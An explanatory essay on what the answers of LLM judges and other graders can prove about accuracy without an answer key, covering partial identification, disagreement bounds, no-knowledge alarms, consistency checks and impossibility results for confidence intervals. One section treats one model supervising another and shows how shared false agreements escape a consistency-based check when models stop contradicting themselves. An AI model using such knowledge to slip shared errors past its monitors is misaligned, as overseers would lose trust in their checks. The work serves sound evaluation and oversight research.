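# What a Model's Answers Can Prove About Its Accuracy When No Answer Key Exists

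## What is claimed, what is observed, and when data settle a claim

The accuracy of a test taker, human or machine, is the share of questions it answers correctly. Evaluators usually measure accuracy by comparing each answer with an answer key and counting the matches. Sometimes no key exists. A hospital may have two tests for a disease but no way to establish which patients have it. A company may run three programs that classify messages as harmful or harmless but have no trusted record of which messages are harmful. The evaluator then has only the answers and can see where they agree and disagree. Statisticians, econometricians and psychometricians (who study how to measure abilities) have each worked out part of what this pattern of agreement and disagreement implies about accuracy.

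This matters in practice because large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now grade other models on work that has no answer key. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call this practice the dominant way of evaluating language models. These grades are themselves answers that may be wrong.

### Stating the claim

A judge is any person or model that gives a verdict on an item. The claim "This judge is 90% accurate" is too vague to test. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues, 2025) lists what a claim about a diagnostic test must specify in advance: the population, the condition to detect, the test itself, the measure of accuracy, and how to handle events that spoil a result, such as a patient coughing during a scan. The same list applies to claims about a judge. An item's label is its correct answer, from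 a source that the evaluator trusts for the purpose. Accuracy is the share of items in a stated population on which the verdict matches the label.

With yes/no verdicts a judge can go wrong in two ways, and one figure for accuracy blends them. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive items that the judge calls positive. Specificity is the share of truly negative items that the judge calls negative. The blend depends on prevalence, the share of items whose true label is positive:

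accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against checklists of ten elements. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdict on every element was known. The model accepted 10.4% of the absent elements (a specificity of 0.896) and rejected 0.1% of the present ones (a sensitivity of 0.999). About 55% of the elements were present, and accuracy was 0.953. With the same error rates, accuracy would have been 0.906 if 10% of the elements had been present and 0.989 if 90% had been. Because accuracy depends on prevalence, *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing judges by the unweighted average of sensitivity and specificity, which does not change with prevalence.

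Averaging removes the effect of prevalence, but not every effect of the population. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) stress in *STARD 2015*, a reporting standard for diagnostic studies, that a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with the setting and with how patients present. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* cites an exercise test for coronary artery disease whose sensitivity was 30% in women and 64% in men. Likewise, the sensitivity of a judge that catches blatant errors but misses subtle ones will vary with the mix of errors. The population tested must also be the one the claim is about. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions, and the two can differ.

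Spoiled results deserve more attention than they usually get. Zhu's judge returned readable verdicts for only 180 of 210 answers, and two questions had no readable verdict for any of their fourteen answers. The accuracy of 0.953 covers only the 180. Counting the other 30 verdicts as wrong, which Fierenz and colleagues call the setback strategy, gives 0.82. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things.

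### Correct according to whom

Labels must come from a reference standard, which Bossuyt and colleagues define as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present. They reserve "gold standard" for a reference standard that never errs. An accuracy study measures agreement with its reference standard, so any error in the standard affects the result.

Some tasks may not have a single right answer. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined ratings of 400 commit messages, the short notes in which programmers describe a change to their code. Six people had scored each message from 0 to 4 on how well it captured the change and on how well it explained the reason. All six gave the same score to 8.5% of the messages on the first question and to 21% on the second. Researchers commonly treat the median of such scores as the truth, which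 the paper calls the "ground-truth illusion". On tasks of this kind, they have to settle for measuring agreement with a named panel instead of accuracy.

The panel's name can matter a great deal. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately on four qualities. One model's scores correlated between 0.43 and 0.61 with the experts' average ratings, depending on the quality, and between 0.03 and 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 that they show no linear relation.)

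The data give little support to the obvious explanation that the crowdworkers were careless, because each one's ratings correlated above 0.6 with the average of the other four. Nor was the model simply too weak, since the experts' own ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the model's did. Going from the smallest to the largest model in the same family, a 64-fold increase in size, raised average agreement with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left agreement with the crowd near zero. The experts' ratings separated the systems that had written the summaries, whereas the crowd's varied mainly with the source article. It is unclear why the panels diverged, because they also followed different procedures. The experts rated twice and saw one another's first scores before the second round. Narayanan shows that the panels are not interchangeable but leaves open whether either is right. One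 dataset cannot show how common such gaps are, but it does show that the claim that a model "agrees with humans" is incomplete unless it specifies which humans.

### Three judges and 1,000 answers

Suppose three judges each give a yes/no verdict on the same 1,000 answers, where "yes" means the answer is acceptable. Assume each answer has one true label, which nobody has recorded. All three judges agree on 510 answers. On each of the other 490, one judge disagrees with the other two.

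| Pattern | Shared or lone verdict is yes | Shared or lone verdict is no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 255 | 255 | 510 |
| Judge 1 stands alone | 55 | 55 | 110 |
| Judge 2 stands alone | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Judge 3 stands alone | 115 | 115 | 230 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Two judges agree when all three agree or when the third disagrees with both. Judges 1 and 2 therefore agree on 510 + 230 = 740 answers, a rate of 0.74. The rate is 0.66 for judges 1 and 3 and 0.62 for judges 2 and 3. Each judge says yes 500 times.

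The only evidence is the eight counts in the body of the table, and none of them measures accuracy. Judge 3 dissents most often, but it would take a further argument to show that it is the weakest of the three, because a judge can be outvoted and still be right.

### Too few data, or the wrong kind

Suppose the 1,000 answers are a random sample from a much larger set. The agreement rate of 0.74 then has a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.027 at the usual 95% confidence level. A sample of 100,000 would shrink the margin to about 0.003. This is an estimation problem, which more data can solve. An identification problem remains however much data the evaluator collects, because two different states of the world would produce the same data.

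Economists ran into the second problem when they tried to infer supply and demand from market records. In the simplest example in Koopmans's *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949), each period's price and quantity lie where a demand line crosses a supply line, and both lines shift unpredictably. Suppose someone adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation and presents the sum as the demand equation. The sum has the right form and fits every observation, so more observations cannot show that it is the wrong equation. Outside knowledge can show this if, for example, we know that rainfall shifts supply and has no place in the demand equation. The sum contains rainfall, so it cannot be the demand equation, and a large enough sample determines the true demand line.

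To separate the two problems, Koopmans imagined an investigator who already knows the full probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample provides, and asked what that investigator still could not determine. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, concluded from this that larger samples sharpen the inferences researchers can already make, while new kinds of inference require new knowledge of the population or a new way of gathering data. A hundred labels would give the evaluator of the three judges a new kind of data, which another million unlabelled verdicts would not.

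The formal definition follows the same idea. Write *y* for a pattern of verdicts, such as yes-yes-no, and *p*(*y*) for its share in an unlimited sample. Write θ for prevalence, and *f*₁(*y*) and *f*₀(*y*) for the share of the pattern among truly positive and truly negative items. Then, as Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) set out in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*,

*p*(*y*) = θ · *f*₁(*y*) + (1 − θ) · *f*₀(*y*)

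The evaluator observes only the left-hand side. A value of θ is a candidate if the assumptions allow some *f*₁ and *f*₀ that make the two sides equal for every pattern. The candidates form the identified set, and the identified set for a judge's accuracy is defined the same way. A quantity is identified when its set contains one value, partially identified when the set contains more than one value but not the full range, and unidentified when the data and assumptions rule out no values.

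All three cases can arise from judge 1's verdicts alone. Half of those verdicts are yes. We assume that this is the exact long-run share, so there is no sampling error, and we want to find the prevalence of acceptable answers.

- Suppose the evaluator knows from elsewhere that judge 1's sensitivity and specificity are both exactly 0.9. Then 0.5 = 0.9θ + 0.1(1 − θ), and θ can only be 0.5.
- Suppose instead that both are known to be at least 0.9. The yes verdicts must cover at least 0.9 of the positive items, so 0.9θ cannot exceed 0.5 and θ is at most 0.556. The same reasoning about the no verdicts puts θ at 0.444 or more.
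- If the evaluator knows nothing about the judge, θ may be anything from 0, where all the yes verdicts are false alarms, to 1, where all the no verdicts are misses.

The limits 0.444 and 0.556 are sharp bounds, meaning that no narrower range follows without more data or assumptions. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, contrasts a sharp region with an outer region, which contains every admissible value and perhaps some inadmissible ones. An outer region is still valid and often easier to compute, but it is less informative than the sharp region.

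From here on, "provable", "bounded" and "unknowable" mean identified, partially identified and unidentified. A bounded quantity can still settle a particular claim. If θ is known only to lie between 0.444 and 0.556, the bounds prove that fewer than 60% of the answers are acceptable and refute the claim that more than 60% are, but they leave open whether most are. "Unknowable" means unidentified from the data and assumptions at hand, not unknowable by any method. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) states that identification is always relative to a target, the data observed and the assumptions maintained, so the verdict can change if any of these changes.

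Assumptions therefore partly substitute for labels, and some are more credible than others. An evaluator might assume conditional independence, meaning that once the true label is fixed, one judge's errors carry no information about another's. Another might adopt an item response model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the test taker's ability and the item's difficulty. Either assumption can narrow a range to a single number, but Koopmans and Reiersøl warned in 1950, in a passage that Molinari quotes, against adopting an assumption for that reason alone. Manski and Molinari both recommend the safer approach of first asking what the data imply without such assumptions, then adding them step by step and reporting how each one changes the conclusion.

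### Consistency and correctness

Without labels, evaluators can measure only consistency, so that is often what they report. Psychometricians call it reliability, which Lee and Harris (2025) define in *Reliability in Educational Measurement* as how far scores stay the same over replications of a measurement procedure. Unlike the everyday sense of "reliable", the technical sense does not include being right. Lee and Harris note that bias can make a measurement less valid without affecting its reliability.

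A judge that always prefers the first of two answers would give the same verdict every time it repeated a comparison, but its verdicts would not depend on the content of the answers. Norman and colleagues give this example, and they found milder versions among real judges. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had reliability above 0.95 when they judged the same pairs again. Yet even though each pair appeared in both orders, the share of verdicts favoring the first answer was 19 percentage points away from half for Qwen and 12.5 points away for Gemini.

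Agreement between judges is also a form of consistency, and the rates of 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62 in the running example measure it. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, compared how well judges agreed on the comprehensiveness of legal reasoning. Agreement was 0.41 among three model judges and 0.09 among three human annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each model's scores correlated only 0.16 to 0.33 with the humans' average. The result shows that judges can agree with one another for reasons that have little to do with the standard they are supposed to apply. It does not show that the models were wrong, because the humans agreed too little for their average to be a reliable standard.

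Zhu's experiment shows the same gap in a case where the truth is known. KR-20, a common reliability coefficient, reflects how consistently the elements of a checklist rank the answers, and in practice it runs from about 0 to 1. It was 0.5223 on the verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5, which erred on 4.72% of them, and 0.5231 on the error-free verdicts. The two values were this close partly by chance, because the model's errors happened to cluster in a way that raised the coefficient. Scattered errors at the same rates would have given about 0.47. In simulations that held the error rate at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how widely the answers differed in quality. A reader who sees only a low coefficient therefore cannot tell whether the judge is poor or the answers are similar in quality.

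## What disagreement and self-contradiction prove without labels

Inconsistent judgments can show that a judge is wrong, although consistent ones cannot show that a judge is right. If one judge calls an answer acceptable and another calls it unacceptable, one of them has made a mistake, regardless of the topic or how capable the judges are. This reasoning relies only on each item having exactly one right answer, so it requires no theory of how judges err. It does not apply to tasks on which careful people could defend different answers.

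### How much error a disagreement implies

Suppose two judges give yes/no verdicts on the same items and disagree on a share *d* of them. Write *e*₁ and *e*₂ for their error rates and *b* for the share of items on which both are wrong. Where the judges disagree, exactly one verdict matches the label, so the item adds one error to their combined total. Where they agree, the item adds either no errors or two. Therefore

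*e*₁ + *e*₂ = *d* + 2*b*

and since *b* cannot be negative, the two error rates sum to at least *d*. With three or more possible answers, two judges who disagree may both be wrong. A disagreement then adds one error or two, and the inequality still holds.

In the running example, judges 2 and 3 disagree on 38% of the answers. At least one of them is wrong each time they disagree, so their error rates sum to at least 38% and they cannot both have accuracy above 81%. By the same argument, judges 1 and 2 cannot both exceed 87%, and judges 1 and 3 cannot both exceed 83%. The three judges split on 490 answers, and at least one verdict is wrong on each. At least 490 of the 3,000 verdicts are therefore wrong, so the judges' average accuracy is at most 2,510/3,000, or 83.7%. These bounds have no margin of error for the 1,000 answers themselves, but they do if the evaluator extends them to the larger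 set from which the answers came.

The verdicts are compatible with any list of 1,000 labels, so the evaluator can score each judge against different possible answer keys.

| Possible answer key | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The majority is always right | 89% | 85% | 77% | 83.7% |
| Judge 3 is always right | 66% | 62% | 100% | 76.0% |
| The majority is always wrong | 11% | 15% | 23% | 16.3% |

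Whatever the correct answers are, the judges' average accuracy must lie between 16.3% and 83.7%, and both limits are possible. The verdicts alone don't narrow down the accuracy of any single judge, because the answer key could match all of that judge's verdicts or none of them.

An evaluator learns much less from agreement. Two judges who agree on every item must be equally accurate, but their shared accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The 510 unanimous verdicts in the running example could all be right or all be wrong. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds a theory of label-free evaluation on the fact that disagreement rules out some combinations of accuracy, while complete agreement is consistent with everyone being right or everyone being wrong.

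The bound predates language models. In *Co-Validation*, Madani, Pennock and Flake trained two classifiers by the same method on separate halves of a labelled dataset and counted their disagreements on unlabelled items. If the two training sets are drawn independently, both classifiers have the same expected error rate, and the lower bound on that rate rises from *d*/2 to (1 − √(1 − 2*d*))/2. With *d* = 0.26, it rises from 13% to 15.4%. The bound can still be far too low. On eight classification tasks with randomly chosen training data, the researchers used the larger of this bound and the error on the training data as their estimate, and this estimate was below the true error of the classifiers trained on half the data. In the extreme case they describe, a training method always produces classifiers that give the same constant answer, so they never disagree, however often they are wrong.

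Two neural networks that each have error rate *e* can disagree on any share of items from 0 to 2*e*, depending on how many errors they have in common. *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* (Jiang and Baek, 2022) reports that when the same network was trained twice with different random seeds, the disagreement rate was very close to *e*. When the two rates are equal, the equation above implies that each network shares half of its errors with the other. The match between disagreement and error is an empirical regularity, and unlabelled verdicts cannot confirm that it holds for a new pair of models.

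### Listing every possible scorecard

The bound on error rates uses only the number of disagreements. Corrada-Emmanuel asks more generally which complete scorecards are still possible, given the counts of what each test taker answered. A scorecard gives the number of labels of each kind in the answer key and how many of each kind the test taker got right. Because these unknowns are whole numbers and the constraints on them are linear, the search is an integer linear programme.

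His simplest example is a ten-item test on which every label is *a* or *b*. Here *Q* is the number of *a* labels in the key, *A* is the number of those the test taker got right, and *B* is the number of *b* labels it got right.

1. Before anyone sees the responses, *Q* can be anything from 0 to 10, *A* anything from 0 to *Q*, and *B* anything from 0 to 10 − *Q*. Adding up the combinations gives 286 possible scorecards.
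2. The test taker answers *a* four times and *b* six times. It cannot have more correct *a* answers than *a* answers, so *A* is at most 4, and likewise *B* is at most 6. These inequalities leave 210 scorecards.
3. The six *b* answers consist of the *B* correct ones and the *Q* − *A* items whose label was really *a*. So *B* + *Q* − *A* = 6, and this equality leaves 35.

The last figure is easy to check. Any number of the four *a* answers may be right, from none to all, and so may any number of the six *b* answers. That makes 5 × 7 = 35 combinations, and each fixes *Q*. (In one passage the paper prints 285 and 235 where direct counting gives 286 and 210.)

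For example, the scorecard *Q* = 7, *A* = 3 and *B* = 1 satisfies the inequalities but not the equality. If only one of the six *b* answers is right, the other five were given to items labelled *a*. The key has seven such items, so the test taker got two of them right, not three.

The responses reduce the possible scorecards from 286 to 35 but don't rule out any score, because the 35 include every score from 0 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. Someone who also knows how many of each label the key contains can limit the score. If six labels are *a*, for example, the equality becomes *A* = *B*, and since *A* is at most 4, the test taker has at most eight right answers. Each possible make-up of the key sets its own limit.

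### Alarms that need no answer key

A user can apply those limits to test several graders at once. The user sets a minimum accuracy, such as more than 50% on every label. For each possible make-up of the answer key, a program then checks whether the graders' totals would allow every grader to meet the minimum. If no make-up allows it, at least one grader must be falling short. Corrada-Emmanuel calls this a no-knowledge alarm.

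*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) gives an example that can be checked by hand. Three language models graded 281 answers that a fourth, Google's PaLM 2, had given to arithmetic problems. Mistral Large called only 27 of the answers incorrect, so it could have caught more than half of the incorrect answers only if there were at most 53 of them. GPT-4 Turbo called only 47 correct, so it could have recognised more than half of the correct answers only if there were at most 93 of them. Those limits allow at most 146 answers in total, but there were 281, so the two models cannot both have been more than 50% accurate on both the correct and the incorrect answers.

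The correct verdicts were available, and they show that both models had failed. Mistral Large caught 26 of 237 incorrect answers, and GPT-4 Turbo recognised 21 of 44 correct ones. Without them, the alarm could prove only that at least one of the two models had failed. It did not go off when the researchers paired Mistral Large with the third checker, Claude Haiku, because both could have met the minimum if between 12 and 53 of PaLM 2's answers had been incorrect. Anyone who knew that PaLM 2 had made at least 54 mistakes could have proved from Mistral Large's own totals that it had failed.

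The example in the later papers does not hold up as well. It uses 25 items from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a grader compares answers from two chatbots and prefers *a*, prefers *b* or calls a tie. One grader, a vote among the benchmark's creators, gave 5 *a*'s, 10 *b*'s and 10 ties. The other, GPT-4, gave 4 *a*'s, 18 *b*'s and 3 ties. The correct answers could be divided among the three labels in 351 ways. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm would trigger for any required minimum accuracy above 46% on every label. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) presents the same case with a minimum of 50%.

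Recomputing from the printed totals gives a different threshold. If the key has 6 *a*'s, 15 *b*'s and 4 ties, the creators' vote could be right on 5, 10 and 4 of these, and GPT-4 on 4, 15 and 3, so both could reach at least two thirds on every label. For both to exceed two thirds on every label, the key could contain at most 5 *a*'s, 14 *b*'s and 4 ties, which accounts for only 23 of the 25 items. The alarm therefore triggers only if the user demands more than two thirds. The totals could not prove the alarm's conclusion at 50%, although it was true there too, since GPT-4 matched a vote of human experts on only about 14% of the ties.

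Totals also omit the item-by-item comparison, which can determine whether an alarm triggers. In the running example, every judge says yes exactly 500 times. If the key also had 500 yes labels, all three could be perfect as far as the totals show, so an alarm based on totals would never trigger. An alarm based on paired verdicts triggers if the user requires every judge to exceed 81% on both labels, because judges 2 and 3 cannot both do so. It does not trigger at any lower setting, because the judges could score 85%, 81% and 81% on each label. They would get those scores if the majority were wrong on only 40 answers, half of them yes and half no, all from the set where judge 3 disagrees with the other two. Corrada-Emmanuel describes the paired version as a further layer of constraints, which can only shrink the set of scorecards that the totals allow.

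This kind of alarm gives no false positives as long as its premise holds, but it doesn't show which grader is faulty or what the fault is. It also doesn't trigger if all the graders fail in the same way. When it does trigger, it shows only that no answer key would let every grader meet the minimum, possibly because the test has no valid key. An evaluator who suspects that an existing key is wrong can enter it as one more test taker. If the alarm then triggers, the graders and the key cannot all be as good as required, but the alarm doesn't show which of them is at fault.

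Corrada-Emmanuel suggests applying the same logic to human experts whose votes serve as an answer key. Human graders on MT-Bench agree about 80% of the time. If each comparison has one right answer, two experts who disagree on 20% of items have an average accuracy of at most 90%. He argues that researchers who publish a key based on disagreeing experts should report a limit like this next to the agreement rate. The limit would be useful, but it describes only the best case, and any mistakes the experts share would lower their real accuracy.

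### Contradictions within one model

A single model can disagree with itself. Suppose we ask it whether more than half of US senators will be women in 2035, then ask separately whether half or fewer will be. A yes to one question implies a no to the other, so if the model says yes to both, the argument about two judges applies and one of its answers is wrong.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this idea into a general method for tasks on which people cannot judge individual answers. Each check uses a rule about how the true answers to related questions must be related. A model that breaks the rule must have given at least one wrong answer, but the check does not identify which one. Software engineers had long used the same principle, called metamorphic testing, to find bugs in programs whose correct output they did not know.

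One of the three test areas was forecasting. The probabilities of an event and of its negation must add up to 1. GPT-3.5-turbo missed this total by more than 0.2 on 52.6% of 175 question pairs, and GPT-4 did so on 10.9%. The gap between the models was much smaller on a harder check using Bayes' rule, which links the probabilities of two events to the probability of each given the other, with strong violation rates of 68.6% and 58.8%. Both models are now old, so we can infer little about current systems from these rates, but the method works the same way on any model.

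Checking for self-contradiction also works when the system is far stronger than the person checking it. In a chess position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board cannot change who is winning. Fluri and colleagues gave 200,000 such positions, in several orientations, to Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any human. Its evaluations, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, differed by more than 0.1 for 6.1% of the positions and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%. A beginner can tell that at least one evaluation in such a pair is wrong without knowing which is better.

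For probabilities, the size of a contradiction matters as well as its existence. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures it as the profit that a trader could lock in by betting against the forecaster, whichever way the event turns out. If the forecaster gives probability *p* to an event and *q* to its negation, the guaranteed profit under a logarithmic scoring rule is

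−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

The profit is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1, about 0.04 when both are 0.6, and about 1.02 when both are 0.9. The sum exceeds 1 by four times as much in the last case as in the second, but the profit is about 25 times as large, so the measure puts most weight on confident contradictions.

Passing such checks proves little about accuracy. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question satisfies the negation rule, gives the same answer to every paraphrase and obeys Bayes' rule, yet its forecasts contain no information. A model can also improve on one check while getting worse on others. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together, its strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations on paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and those of Bayes' rule from 58.8% to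 68.6%. A model may also pass because the search for failures was weak. For one version of the chess program, a search that evolved positions towards inconsistency found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did.

### Certifying errors that two models share

Neither kind of check so far detects the case that most worries people who use one model to supervise another, in which both models accept the same false claim. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) calls this a false agreement and shows that combining the two checks can expose some of these cases.

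The method uses complement pairs, pairs of claims in which exactly one is true. Two readers (the paper's term for any source of true/false verdicts) judge each claim separately. For any pair, the evaluator can work out what would follow if either claim were the false one.

| What the two readers accept | False agreement if claim 1 is false | False agreement if claim 2 is false |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers accept both claims | Yes | Yes |
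| Claim 1 is the only one both accept | Yes | No |
| Claim 2 is the only one both accept | No | Yes |
| Neither claim has both readers' acceptance | No | No |

When both readers accept both claims in a pair, they share an error no matter which claim is false. The share of pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor, and the true rate of false agreement cannot be lower. The rate also cannot be higher than the share of pairs with at least one claim that both readers accept. Both limits are sharp because the labels of one pair do not constrain those of another, so one possible answer key puts the rate at the lower limit and another puts it at the upper limit.

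The gap between the limits comes from what the paper calls a flip, in which a reader accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Suppose both readers accept claim 1 and reject claim 2. They have both judged the pair correctly if claim 1 is true, and both flipped it if claim 2 is true. The four verdicts are the same either way, so no analysis of them can show which case holds, and collecting more pairs would not help.

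Gorbett and colleagues illustrate this with comparisons of two numbers, such as the claim that 61 is smaller than 72 and the opposite claim that it is larger. Suppose that, out of 100 such pairs, both readers accept the false claim in ten, and in six of those ten they both accept the true claim as well. The rate of false agreement is 10%, but without labels the evaluator can prove only 6%, because only in those six pairs do both readers accept both claims. In the other four, at least one reader accepts only the false claim. If the other reader accepts both claims, its contradiction is visible but doesn't prove that the two share an error. If both accept only the false claim, the evaluator sees no contradiction or disagreement. Suppose also that both readers accept only the true claim in the remaining 90 pairs. They then share at least one accepted claim in every pair, and without labels that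 claim might be false, so the evaluator can conclude only that the rate of false agreement is between 6% and 100%.

The floor applies to errors across the claims and their complements combined. If a judge accepts both "this answer is acceptable" and "this answer is unacceptable", one of those verdicts is wrong, but the wrong one may be the verdict on the complement. Adding complements to the running example would therefore not raise the minimum of 490 errors among the original 3,000 verdicts.

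### What the floor found in practice

Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 openly available models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They could build complement pairs for four datasets: short factual statements (3,830 pairs); BoolQ, yes/no questions about a passage (3,258); RTE, which asks whether one text implies another (277); and IMDB, film reviews to classify as positive or negative (5,000). For each claim, they recorded the probability that the model would answer "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true.

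Many of the models accepted claims too readily, which makes double acceptances common and the floor look better than it otherwise would. The researchers therefore also tested a separate threshold for each model, set so that the model accepted claims as often as a linear probe did. The probe was a simple classifier they had trained to read true/false verdicts from the model's internal activity. With these thresholds, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted on BoolQ, RTE and IMDB was false, depending on the dataset. The floor proved that at least 2% to 11% was false. On the factual statements, less than 3% of what the pair jointly accepted was false.

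The counting used no labels, but the probes that set the thresholds had needed them. An evaluator without labels would have to pick a threshold some other way. The floor would be valid at any threshold, though it could be higher or lower. The upper limit was of little use. At the models' original thresholds, it was between 71% and 94% for the typical pair, depending on the dataset, while actual false agreement was between 2% and 33%.

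These rates also come from models giving one-word answers. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the six models that supported it, so the rates may not apply to a judge that reasons before giving its verdict.

### Why a more consistent model is harder to check

The floor depends on self-contradiction, so it shrinks as readers become more consistent, whether or not they become more accurate. Gorbett and colleagues measured this by using the labels afterwards to sort the false agreements. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of false agreements that the floor certified, and the second is the percentage in which both readers flipped the pair. In the rest, one reader contradicted itself and the other flipped the pair.

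| Source of the verdicts | BoolQ | RTE | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers, original threshold | 74 / 5 | 71 / 4 | 85 / 1 |
| Model answers, threshold matched to the probe | 33 / 29 | 30 / 27 | 45 / 17 |
| Probe trained on one claim from each pair | 20 / 50 | 46 / 24 | 32 / 31 |
| Probe trained on both claims | 5 / 73 | 21 / 47 | 34 / 26 |

Removing the models' bias towards answering yes more than halved the certified share on BoolQ and RTE and nearly halved it on IMDB. Training a probe on both claims of each pair, which teaches it to give opposite verdicts, had a similar effect on BoolQ and RTE. On BoolQ the certified share fell from 20% to 5%, and shared flips rose from half of all false agreements to almost three quarters. On IMDB this kind of probe did not follow the pattern, although a second kind did.

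A low floor can therefore mean either that two models rarely share errors or that they share many without contradicting themselves. Training a model to stop contradicting itself will lower the floor even if the model still accepts the same false claims. The floor is more informative as an audit of one safeguard, in which a system asks about complements and discards contradictory verdicts. It shows how much shared error that filter would remove, but not how much would get through.

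These results also require the two claims in each pair to be complements, so that exactly one is true. Suppose a program generates the pair "The drug is safe for adults" and "The drug is unsafe for children", and both are true. Two accurate readers will accept both, and the evaluator will record a certified shared error that never happened. If both claims are false, as when "larger than" and "smaller than" compare two equal numbers, an accurate reader will reject both, and a check on a single model will wrongly report a contradiction.

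Of the four datasets, only the factual statements pair each claim with its logical negation. In BoolQ and RTE, exactly one claim in each pair is true according to the benchmark's labels. The IMDB pairs are valid only if every review is either positive or negative, and a mixed review could break that convention. The 2 to 11% certified on these three datasets depends on these conventions.

An evaluator who cannot guarantee that every pair contains a false claim can still get a valid bound by limiting the share of pairs that don't. If at most a share *m* of the pairs has two true claims, at most that share of the pairs can produce spurious double acceptances, so the floor minus *m* is a valid minimum for the share of pairs with a real shared error. The correction matters most when the floor is low. A floor of 2% would fall to zero if one pair in fifty might have two true claims.

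## What no quantity of unlabelled answers can show

Disagreement among judges limits how accurate they can be as a group, but judge 1's own accuracy could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Collecting a million verdicts instead of 1,000 would not narrow this range, because the correct label for each new verdict is also unknown.

### Why any prevalence fits

Chen and colleagues prove a result of this kind for any number of judges, prompts and repetitions. Their target is the prevalence θ, and the proof starts from the mixture equation, in which the evaluator observes only *p*(*y*), the share of each pattern of verdicts:

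*p*(*y*) = θ · *f*₁(*y*) + (1 − θ) · *f*₀(*y*)

Suppose that *f*₁ and *f*₀, the pattern's shares among positive and negative items, are both equal to *p*. Then for every θ from 0 to 1,

θ · *p*(*y*) + (1 − θ) · *p*(*y*) = *p*(*y*)

That line is the whole proof. Every prevalence fits the data, so the data alone rule out none.

If the two distributions are equal, the judges' verdicts are unrelated to the labels. For instance, all three judges in the running example might reward long answers, even though length is unrelated to whether an answer is acceptable. The judges would still agree with one another far more often than chance. Randomly labelling 200 of the 1,000 answers as acceptable creates such a case. About a fifth of the answers with each verdict pattern would be among those 200, including about 51 of the 255 that all three judges accepted. Randomly labelling 800 answers as acceptable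 instead would fit the eight counts equally well.

Each judge here is right about half the time at any prevalence only because it says yes to exactly half the answers. A judge that ignored content and said yes 80% of the time would have an accuracy of 80% if every answer were acceptable and 20% if none were. Other accuracies require *f*₁ and *f*₀ to differ, as they do when the key copies one judge's verdicts, and this is also possible without further assumptions.

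### Plausible assumptions that leave the range intact

Every prevalence from 0 to 1 still fits even if we assume, as seems safe, that acceptable answers draw at least as many yes votes as unacceptable ones. Chen and colleagues consider three versions of this assumption. The weakest compares only the average number of yes votes. A stronger one requires that, for every number *s*, acceptable answers are at least as likely as unacceptable ones to get *s* or more yes votes. The strongest requires that the ratio *f*₁/*f*₀ never fall as the number of yes votes rises. The result holds for all three because each allows the two distributions to be equal.

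Replacing "at least as many" with "more" barely helps. For every θ strictly between 0 and 1, the evaluator can make *f*₁ slightly more favorable than *p* and *f*₀ slightly less, while keeping their weighted average equal to *p*. The evaluator has to specify how large the difference is. In the running example, the average answer gets 1.5 yes votes out of three. If acceptable answers average at least two and unacceptable ones at most one, then θ must lie between 0.25 and 0.75. The evaluator would need some reason beyond the verdicts to believe in a gap of that size.

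### What a valid confidence interval must look like

More data usually make a confidence interval narrower. Chen and colleagues prove that this cannot happen here. Suppose a procedure turns *n* patterns of verdicts into an interval *C* for the prevalence. Suppose also that *C* contains the true prevalence with probability at least 1 − α under every possible relation between verdicts and labels, including none at all. Then, whatever the distribution of the verdicts,

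P(*C* = [0, 1]) ≥ 1 − 2α

A 95% interval has α = 0.05, so a valid procedure must return the entire range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

1. The verdicts could have come from judges who ignore the labels when every answer is acceptable, so the interval must include 1 with probability at least 1 − α.
2. They could equally have come from such judges when no answer is acceptable, so the interval must include 0 with the same probability.
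3. The interval therefore misses one end or the other with probability at most 2α, and an interval that includes both ends is the whole range.

The result does not depend on the sample size *n*. Anyone who reports a narrow interval from unlabelled verdicts has either assumed that the judges are informative or overstated the interval's coverage.

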